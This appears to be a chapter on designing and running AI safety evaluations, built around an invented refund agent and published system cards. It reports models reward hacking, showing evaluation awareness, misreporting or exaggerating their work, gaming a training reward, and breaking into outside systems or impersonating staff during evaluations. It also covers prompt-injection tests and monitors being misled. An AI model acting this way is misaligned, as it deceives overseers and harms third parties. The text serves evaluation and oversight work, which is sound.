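Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, recommend writing down the proposed action, the alternatives, and the exact claim that would justify the action before designing an evaluation. They draw on their experience at Microsoft and have not tested whether the advice leads to better decisions, but it makes sense because different decisions need different evidence. One confirmed case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict the model, without measuring a failure rate. Choosing between two models requires testing both on the same cases under the same conditions. Predicting how often customers will lose money requires test requests that resemble real ones and appear in their real proportions, so a set of attacks chosen because they work can't be used for this.

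OpenAI sorts some of its tests by the decision they inform. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess whether a model had reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability from "additional informational assessments".

The company has to decide whether to let the refund agent pay refunds by itself to all customers from a fixed date. It could instead have staff approve every payment, or delay the launch. The claim that would justify launching is that this version pays refunds only to account holders and still pays nearly all of those who are owed one. The test is worth running only if some result could change someone's choice among these options.

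### From the risk to a construct

An evaluator has to define the terms in even a precise-sounding statement like "Pays refunds only to the account holder." Store credit has to count as payment, because anyone with the code can spend it. An attempt that the payment system rejects does not count for the launch decision, since no money moved, but it would count for a team deciding whether the model needs more training.

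Broader constructs need more of this work. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. They note that a team could measure "helpfulness" by completed tasks, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, each of which captures something different. They also describe an earlier study in which practitioners asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text. A team that starts from a metric may never ask whether it measures what the team cares about.

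Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of the same model with different safeguards, shows how much a test result depends on the definition of a harmful response. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, almost two percentage points below Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose, then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use, though a drug-treatment charity might well have passed some of them.

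### Choosing the cases

Clear violations are the easiest cases to write and grade. They help catch regressions, but models soon score near the maximum on a test made only of them. Anthropic uses prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, so it can detect when a model refuses a request in English but fulfils it in Hindi.

Ambiguous requests test whether the model can separate the harmful part from the rest. One of Anthropic's testers asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. People disagree about how to grade such cases, so reporting them separately is sensible. For the refund agent, the husband's request for a refund on his wife's order is ambiguous until policy staff make a rule.

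Long conversations can reveal failures that a single prompt misses. Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, then another Claude model plays the user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Reviewers found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. On elections, it responded harmlessly to 99.67% of harmful single prompts but behaved appropriately in only 90% of long conversations. The long conversations were adversarial by design, so length alone may not explain the gap. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. However, long conversations take longer to run and grade, and a simulated user may behave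 differently each time.

Including legitimate requests in an evaluation shows whether a model wrongly refuses them. Without them, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Anthropic tests its coding agent with 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate ones, running each ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 scored 83.6% and 99.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models evaluated but refused malicious ones at the lowest, so either result alone would have been misleading.

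The legitimate requests have to resemble the harmful ones. Almost any agent will answer a question about opening hours, so including one would only make the false-refusal rate look better. Anthropic's legitimate coding prompts include requests to test websites for vulnerabilities, which look much like preparation for an attack.

### Where the cases come from

Experts can write test cases for attacks that no user has tried yet. But their time is expensive, and they tend to write about harms they have already worked on. A fraud investigator might write 50 cases about stolen order numbers and none about a customer who mistypes one.

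Real traffic shows how people phrase requests. Anthropic based its election prompts on patterns in real use, and it also has a tool that protects privacy by grouping conversations into broad topics. But a new product has no traffic, just as it has no incident records. Palia and colleagues also warn that removing personal details from a case may remove the context that made it realistic. In a refund chat, the name and order number distinguish an account holder from a stranger, so an evaluator would have to replace them with consistent invented ones.

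A model can generate thousands of test cases in an afternoon. Many will repeat the same idea in different words, and the messages will probably be better spelled and more patient in tone than those from real customers. Someone should read a sample and delete near-duplicates before counting 400 generated cases as 400 separate pieces of evidence.

Collections of past failures have their own biases. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Contestants often tailored their attacks to the models they were targeting, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on performance in cases that users flagged. These cases come from real use but leave out failures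 that no user reported.

### The conditions of the test

An evaluator has to decide whether to test the model alone or the full product. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, and 94% of the time on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The samples were small, with a margin of error of 14 points on the lower figure, but the difference is still large. The 94% figure is the relevant one for people who use Claude.ai, while the 60% figure matters more to a company building its own product on the model, which would have to supply its own instructions.

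Testing with the safeguards off shows what someone could do if the safeguards failed. For several tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse, because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. Leaving the safeguards on shows what attackers face today, but can make it unclear which system is being tested. In one coding test, attackers hid instructions in material that Fable 5.1 had to read, and they succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. But a separate safeguard had redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the published rate mostly describes the older model.

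The number of attempts in a test should match how many times the person the team is worried about would try. One attempt per case resembles an ordinary encounter, while many attempts resemble a determined attacker. In the same coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A fraudster can open as many refund chats as they like, so the shop's fraud staff should know both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

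Simulated tools are cheap, safe and consistent, but real tools can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate. Palia and colleagues warn that a simulated tool may lack the access controls that matter most in the real product. For the refund agent, a programmer simulating the payment tool would probably use the same ownership check for every kind of refund, so the test would miss the gap in store credit. A good compromise is to run the real payment code in a test copy of the shop with fake money.

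The test copy should also look like the live shop, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Evaluators need to record even small settings. When Anthropic updated a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a reader comparing two reports without knowing the settings had changed might think they are.

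### Who or what grades the answers

An exact check is a program that compares the outcome with the expected one. It is fast and consistent, and anyone can rerun it. Anthropic uses one in a cybersecurity test where an automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times to achieve a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. A program then checks whether the files are encrypted.

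Exact checks can still be wrong. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It suspects the automatic scoring rejects some valid designs and passes others that would not work in biology, and it plans to stop using the test. Models can also satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on Gray Swan's tests, gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

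Human experts can judge answers that no program can score, but they are slow and don't always agree. Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a weapon. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. An average would not match any of their opinions, so it is better to publish the individual ratings, as Anthropic did. People can also change their standards as they see more answers, which van der Maden and colleagues call "criteria drift". Regrading some early answers at the end would reveal this.

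Model graders can apply a written rubric to thousands of conversations in a few hours. In 2025, Anthropic described using its own models to grade its usage-policy tests, with human review as an additional check. The rubric has to test for harm rather than tone. In one election test, a user repeatedly asked for a list of political supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining but also described how someone could construct such a list, so a grader that checked only for refusals would have passed it.

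### Checking a model grader against people

van der Maden and colleagues warn that model graders may introduce systematic biases and "recursive validation problems", where a team uses one model to check another and then needs something to check the checker. Model graders tend to favour long answers and answers written in a style like their own. When they compare two answers, the order can affect the choice. A good agreement figure from someone else's product says little about how the grader will do on a new one, because agreement depends on the rubric, the kind of case and how common failures are.

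Suppose that the shop also wants to know whether the refund agent tells strangers what another customer ordered. The payment ledger can't answer that, so a model grader has to read the chats. To validate it, an evaluator could take these steps:

1. Select 300 chats that cover every type of case, including some that the grader passed and some that it failed.
2. Have two people label each chat without seeing the grader's answer or each other's.
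3. Measure how often the two people agree. If they often disagree, the rubric is unclear and should be fixed first.
4. Settle the disagreements, then compare the grader with the final labels.
5. Change the grader's instructions if necessary, and test the new version on chats that nobody used while revising it.

In this invented example, people find leaks in 30 of the 300 chats. The grader flags 21 of those 30 and wrongly flags 3 of the other 270, so it agrees with people on 288 chats, or 96%. Agreement is high mainly because most chats have no leak. A grader that answered "no leak" every time would score 90%, and this one misses 9 of the 30 leaks.

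Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance. People report a leak in 10% of chats and the grader in 8%, so they would agree by chance 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 83.6% of the time. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.96 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.76. Many researchers would call that good agreement, but kappa doesn't distinguish missed leaks from false alarms. The evaluator should therefore report the rate of each, and can later use both rates to correct the test's result.

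The evaluator can also check the grader for specific biases by adding harmless padding to some answers and seeing whether the grades change, or by comparing error rates for short and long chats. If the grader and the agent use the same underlying model, they may share blind spots, so a grader from another developer is a useful comparison. The validation applies only to the grader that people checked. When Anthropic moved the grader that looks for reward hacking in its cybersecurity test to a newer model, among other changes, it reran the test for three earlier models as well as the new one.

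### The agent's word and the payment record

An agent's message that it has paid a refund is weak evidence that it did. Palia and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence that an evaluator could easily mix up. For the refund agent, they are:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "I've refunded your $60" | The agent made a claim | It never called the payment tool |
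| The log contains a call to the payment tool | The agent asked for a payment | The payment system rejected it |
| The tool returned "success" | The tool accepted the request | The payment failed later, or went out twice |
| The ledger has a new $60 entry | Money or credit moved | It went to the wrong person |
| The recipient matches the order's owner | The right person got paid | The shop didn't owe a refund |

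Agents make false or incomplete reports often enough to matter. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found in its internal use that Mythos 5.1 exaggerated how complete its work was, although it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

Checking the ledger takes more engineering than reading the chat. Someone has to build the test shop, restore its records before each case, and write a program that can look up who owns each order. A team that can't do this in time can still report what the agent tried to do, as long as it doesn't claim to know what happened to the money.

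### Setting the metric and the criterion

The metric should report different kinds of failure separately. If a single "safety score" averaged wrong payments with false refusals, a large improvement in one could hide an increase in the other. The metric also needs the right unit. If a fraudster needs only one success, the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack is more informative than the share of attempts that succeed.

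A criterion based on the previous version is easy to set and catches regressions, but a bad product would pass if it were no worse than the last one. A human baseline works well when the question is whether a model can replace an expert or a member of staff. A fixed limit works when the company knows how much harm it can accept, and a limit of zero works when a single failure would show that a control is missing. As van der Maden and colleagues point out, choosing a criterion involves values as well as measurement, so the evaluator shouldn't do it alone.

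Evaluators who write down the criterion in advance should also write down what the test can't settle. Anthropic's compliance framework has a tier for models that can run deceptive influence campaigns almost unaided. In simulated campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with that tier. But the company called the result inconclusive, because the scores were near the maximum and Claude had simulated the people to be persuaded. These are good reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before the test that the people would be simulated. A developer that wants to launch can usually find a fault in a test that went badly, so its doubts are more convincing if it recorded them beforehand.

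### Two published designs

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a typical usage-policy test and a typical test for a severe capability. The usage-policy test is about elections and includes both requests that break the rules, such as those for deceptive material, and harmless requests on similar subjects.

The capability test concerns biological design, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone develop a new weapon. Anthropic ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, then has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The data is unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen it in training. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

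| | Election test | RNA design test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model follow the usage policy without refusing legitimate requests? | Can the model match human experts at a difficult design task? |
| Size | 300 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones | Eight attempts at one task, each with a two-hour limit on tool use |
| Grader | A model with human review, if Anthropic still follows the practice it described in 2025 | Dyno, using the same rubric as for the human participants |
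| Metric | Share of harmful prompts with a harmless response, and share of benign prompts refused | How closely predicted scores follow the real ones, and the score of the best new sequence |
| Criterion | No stated pass mark; Anthropic compares the results with earlier models | Mean above the 75th percentile of the human participants, with a higher level for beating the best of them |

Mythos 5.1 failed on one of the 300 harmful election prompts and refused none of the benign ones. In the RNA test, it scored above the 75th percentile for both prediction and design. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold for helping create new biological weapons. It treats the RNA test as a "necessary but insufficient" early sign, and its expert reviewers had found that the model showed few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. A score above the 75th percentile is therefore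 a reason to look more closely, but it does not settle the launch decision.

The RNA test has no benign half because it measures whether the model can do something, so false refusals are irrelevant. It also needs far fewer cases, since each one takes hours and produces a detailed result. The election test needs hundreds of prompts because it is meant to catch rare mistakes in ordinary use. Without a pass mark, readers can't tell how many failures would have delayed the release.

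### The refund agent's test

The shop's evaluator builds a test with 400 unauthorised requests and 400 legitimate ones. The unauthorised requests come in four groups of 100:

- A visitor who has not logged in gives a real order number.
- A logged-in customer asks for the refund on someone else's order.
- A note on the returns form falsely claims that staff have approved the refund.
- A simulated customer starts with ordinary questions and works towards a refund on someone else's order over a long conversation.

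Half the requests in each group are for store credit and half are for card refunds. A fraud investigator writes the scenarios, support staff correct the wording to match how customers write, and a model produces variations for people to review.

Each unauthorised request is paired with a legitimate one that has the same tone, kind of order and form of refund. In the legitimate request, the logged-in account holder is asking and the shop owes the money. Where the unauthorised request relies on a forged note, the legitimate one has a real approval in the staff system. An agent can't do well on both kinds of request by reacting to suspicious words, because the wording is nearly the same.

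The evaluator runs each request once against the version the shop plans to launch, with its safeguards on. The test shop uses the real payment code and invented money. After each chat, a program compares the payment ledger with a list of who made each request and who owned the order. It records a wrong payment if money or credit goes out on an unauthorised request. It records a false refusal if an account holder has not been paid by the end of a legitimate chat, even if the agent has passed the request to staff. It lists duplicate payments and wrong amounts separately.

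Before the first run, the payments team's engineering lead and the product manager agree on two criteria:

- **Wrong payments:** none in 400. The ownership check should block every one of these requests, so a single payment means that a path is still open. Even a result of zero would not prove that the true rate is zero.
- **False refusals:** no more than 12 in 400, or 3%, which is about how often the shop's human staff wrongly turn customers away.

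If the agent fails the first criterion, staff will have to approve every refund until the engineers fix the problem. If it fails only the second, the shop will delay the launch while the engineers revise the agent's instructions.

### Two tests that would mislead the shop

A simpler version of the test would send the same 800 requests to the model with a simulated payment tool that always returns "success", then have a model grader read the replies. Suppose a stranger asks for a $60 refund and the agent writes, "I can't refund this order to you, but I've added $60 in store credit to apologise for the trouble." The grader could easily record a refusal, although in the live shop the stranger would now have $60 to spend. The test would also raise false alarms when the agent agreed to card refunds that the real payment system would block. The engineers could spend weeks making the replies firmer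 without adding the missing ownership check on store credit.

Another version would use the real payment code and the ledger but leave out the legitimate requests, perhaps because the register entry covers only strangers. An engineer under pressure to pass could add the instruction "if in doubt, do not pay". The agent might then refuse everyone and pass with zero wrong payments in 400. The shop would launch on time, and the support staff would learn about the problem when customers called to ask for their money.

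## Running evaluations before and after a launch

Once a test exists, the evaluator has to fit it into the launch schedule. The product keeps changing while the tests run, and the testing continues after customers arrive. Here is a six-week plan for the refund agent, with what is likely to suffer if the launch date doesn't move:

| Time | What the evaluator does | What suffers if time is short |
|---|---|---|
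| Six weeks before launch | Runs 80 of the 800 cases on an early version, mainly to find faults in the test | The faults turn up during the full run |
| Four weeks | Compares the newest version with the one before it | Nobody knows which change made the agent worse |
| Three weeks | Runs all 800 cases on the version planned for launch | The long conversations, which take the most time |
| Two weeks | Sorts the flagged chats and reads them with support staff | People read only the failures, so wrongly passed chats go unnoticed |
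| One week | Runs all 800 cases again after the engineers' changes | The evaluator repeats only the failed cases and misses new failures |
| Launch week | Writes up the results, the conditions and the known faults | Colleagues receive a number with no explanation |

Delays add up, so human review and retesting are the most likely to run short of time. In its advertisement for a Safety Evaluations analyst, Anthropic prefers people who have worked under "tight, high-stakes timelines" such as launches, where priorities can change with little notice.

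### Early versions and the previous model

Problems take less work to fix during training than after it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was partway through training. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also piling up disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks and continued. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, the company had not noticed a similar tendency until late in training.

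A good result on an early version doesn't show that the final one is safe, because later training can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a policy under which the company tested for severe capabilities whenever a model had used four times the computing power of the last one tested, even in the middle of training. The company also retested its most capable model every three months, since further tuning could make it more capable.

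The evaluator has to start the slow tests first. Anthropic found that question-and-answer sets were quick to run, while trials comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine took much longer, and realistic environments for agents needed the most engineering. A single run can also take too long to repeat on the afternoon before a launch. In a group of cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic later investigated, each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

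To compare a new version of a model with the old one, an evaluator runs both on the same tests, including tests that seem unrelated to the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, released on 15 August and 3 October 2025. OpenAI meant the October update to improve answers to people in distress. Scores rose in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a set of short factual questions, the model made up answers 52% of the time, up from 49%. These declines are small and some may be due to chance, but an evaluator who had tested only conversations about distress would have missed them.

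A model's answers can also change while its scores stay about the same. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on usage-policy tests, but some of Opus 5's answers about reducing the harm from risky behaviour were longer and more detailed than desirable. An evaluator finds such differences by reading answers from both models side by side.

### From the full run to the system card

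For the full run, the evaluator records the exact version, instructions and settings, and asks the engineers not to change them until the run ends. Suppose the program that checks the refund agent's payments flags 27 of the 800 chats. In four of them a stranger received store credit, and in the other 23 an account holder did not get a refund they were owed.

The evaluator reads all 27 failed chats, along with 50 that passed. In 14 of the 23 unpaid cases, the test shop had not restored the order after an earlier chat, so there was nothing to refund. Deleting those cases would leave fewer than the 400 the team agreed on, so the evaluator repairs the records and reruns the cases, and the agent pays all 14. This leaves nine false refusals, within the limit of 12, and four wrong payments, over the limit of zero.

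Reviewers can be tempted to dismiss a flag when a launch is close, especially if they have seen many false alarms that day. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated monitors that look for faulty training tasks, so the faulty tasks stayed in training too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissal. An evaluator could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check a sample.

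After the engineers change the payment system, the evaluator reruns all 800 cases. Wrong payments drop from four to zero, but false refusals, in which the agent turns away honest customers, rise from nine to 11. The agent now meets both criteria. Rerunning only the four failed cases would have missed the increase in false refusals. If the engineers had not finished in time, staff would have had to approve refunds, as the team had agreed.

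Agreeing on limits beforehand also makes them harder to relax under pressure to release. This is partly why Anthropic specified in advance which results would indicate an intolerable risk, though it accepted that limits set this way might be crude.

The evaluator's results then go into the system card, if the company publishes one. The evaluator supplies the scores for both versions, notes any declines and describes the conditions of each test. Publication can come after release. OpenAI put its October update into ChatGPT 24 days before it published the addendum. Two of the tests in the addendum did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI later ran them on that version for comparison.

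### Running tests without harming anyone

Running an evaluation can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models also accessed other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

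The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed login details and a database with several hundred rows of one organisation's data. Anthropic started the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on Friday and notified the organisations on Monday. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

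In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. After the first three disclosures, the office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to the company that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By its own account, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished, which supports the criticism.

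Both developers have since changed how they run such tests. Anthropic wants cybersecurity evaluations to run by default in a sealed environment with no internet access, and evaluators must verify the seal before each one. The instructions to the model must state which targets and actions are allowed. They should be orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims that the model has no access, which may turn out to be false. Evaluators should also confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent that can't complete a task as intended often looks for another way.

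During the run, a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the past incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. Anthropic ran these tests with hindsight, so the live monitors may do less well on new kinds of incident.

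An alert is of little use unless staff have a rule for when to stop the evaluation. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, Axios reports. Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so staff who are unsure can no longer let it continue. The company is also clarifying which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

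The evaluator can put those names and phone numbers in the test plan, along with a contact at any outside supplier and a person responsible for telling anyone affected. Choosing these people in advance saves time. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations after identifying its incidents.

These precautions also use up time before a launch. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models until its partners had adopted the new practices, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. More cases may come to light. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Smaller evaluation companies have had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which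 agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not access private data.

Even a task that has nothing to do with hacking can affect strangers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose site marked the message as spam. The refund agent's test shop could also affect strangers. It uses fake money, but if engineers copied the customer list from the live shop, every test refund would email a real customer. The evaluator should check the list for real customers before the first run and have someone watch the outgoing mail.

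### What live use adds

Customers will use a model in ways that no test set covers, so evaluation continues after launch. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic's Safeguards team works in a cycle. The team writes the usage policy and discusses with the training staff how the model should behave. It tests the model before launch, enforces the policy during use, and studies what it missed. It then uses the findings to update policy, training and detection. For example, if the team finds harmful answers, it can work with the training staff to adjust the rewards used in training, or it can change the standing instructions of a model already in use.

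Classifiers check conversations for particular violations as they happen. At Anthropic, these classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or trained for the task. If a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering. Staff also investigate accounts with repeated violations and may warn or ban the user.

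Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A request for one political comment looks ordinary, but 5,000 such requests from one account may be an influence campaign. Anthropic therefore has a tool that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. Its threat-intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare them with outside reports, and monitor places such as hacker forums. The company also groups conversations by topic to see what people use Claude for, and takes reports from users.

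The company doesn't explain how each source leads to a new test. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

| Source | What the shop notices | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Many chats claim that "head office" has approved a refund | Forged approvals with new wording and new supposed senders |
| Grouped conversations | A large group of chats about returning gifts | People who received a gift ask for the buyer's refund |
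| Account investigation | One person opened 40 chats, each about a different order | A series of chats, graded together, in which no single chat looks suspicious |
| User report | A customer who types slowly lost the chat before the refund went through | Legitimate requests with long pauses |

Before adding a case, the evaluator should check that the old test would have missed it.

Each source also has gaps. A classifier detects only what its designers trained it to detect, and only where it runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover a large set of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. User reports miss any harm that nobody notices, so the shop should also read a random sample of all live chats.

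### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a full cycle of this work. The company says it defines the possible harms, starts to measure them, has outside experts review the definitions, changes the model or product, and measures again.

The report covers suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what conversations involving it look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. Emotional reliance was probably the hardest to define, because enjoying a conversation with a chatbot is not harmful. The company looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

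More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. The agreement looks weaker after adjusting for chance. If each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, 74% agreement would give a kappa, the chance-adjusted measure, of only 0.48.

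OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations were:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Small percentages can still mean many people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converts the 0.07% into about 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI counted possible signs of an emergency, whatever the user had come for, but the article wrongly describes these users as people turning to the chatbot for mental-health help. The three rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

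Such rare events are very hard to count. Suppose that 700 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about 1,000 people. Most of the flagged users would then be false alarms, and there would be more than twice as many flags as real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods and user population change.

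OpenAI estimates that, in live use, answers that fell short of its guides became 65% less common for both mental health and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. These estimates compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so their lower figures don't contradict OpenAI's.

The gains on the pre-launch tests look even larger. The score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, so the failure rate fell by 90%. But OpenAI built the new tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. If a team tests a new model on the old model's failures, the new one will usually do better, even if it would fail as often as the old one on other cases. On the self-harm tests, which OpenAI already had, failures fell by 44% and 47%. The update targeted mental health, so some of the difference is probably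 real, but the 90% likely overstates the improvement.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them, and used automated graders to measure how well it did so. The clinicians are a partial check, though OpenAI recruited them and chose what they reviewed. The figures describe the model's answers and don't show whether fewer people came to harm, which would require information about users' lives after the conversation.

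OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for its future models. This is useful because a later version could lose the improvement by accident. The company cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these, since its definitions and tools will change.

### Keeping old tests useful

After each launch, the evaluator has more tests to maintain, and some become too easy. Anthropic (2026) added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. It makes sense to keep a small part of a saturated test to catch regressions and to spend the time saved on harder cases.

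Other tests go out of date when the rules or the threats change. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its long-conversation tests to follow changes in attackers' behaviour. If the refund agent's shop decides that a husband may collect the refund on his wife's order, some payments that used to count as failures become correct. The evaluator has to relabel those cases, give the test a new version number, and rerun the previous agent on it before comparing that agent with the new one. Under the old labels, an agent that obeys the new rule would look worse than one that doesn't.

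Tests can also be wrong from the start, even when experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems based on real bugs in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems and the bad ones had been removed.

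OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so working fixes failed. Others tested for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

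OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage represents about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the 500. If all of them were impossible to solve, no model could score above about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. A team comparing two models at that level would largely be measuring how they performed on defective problems.

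Some models had probably also been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce details of some original descriptions or fixes, which had been public for years. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

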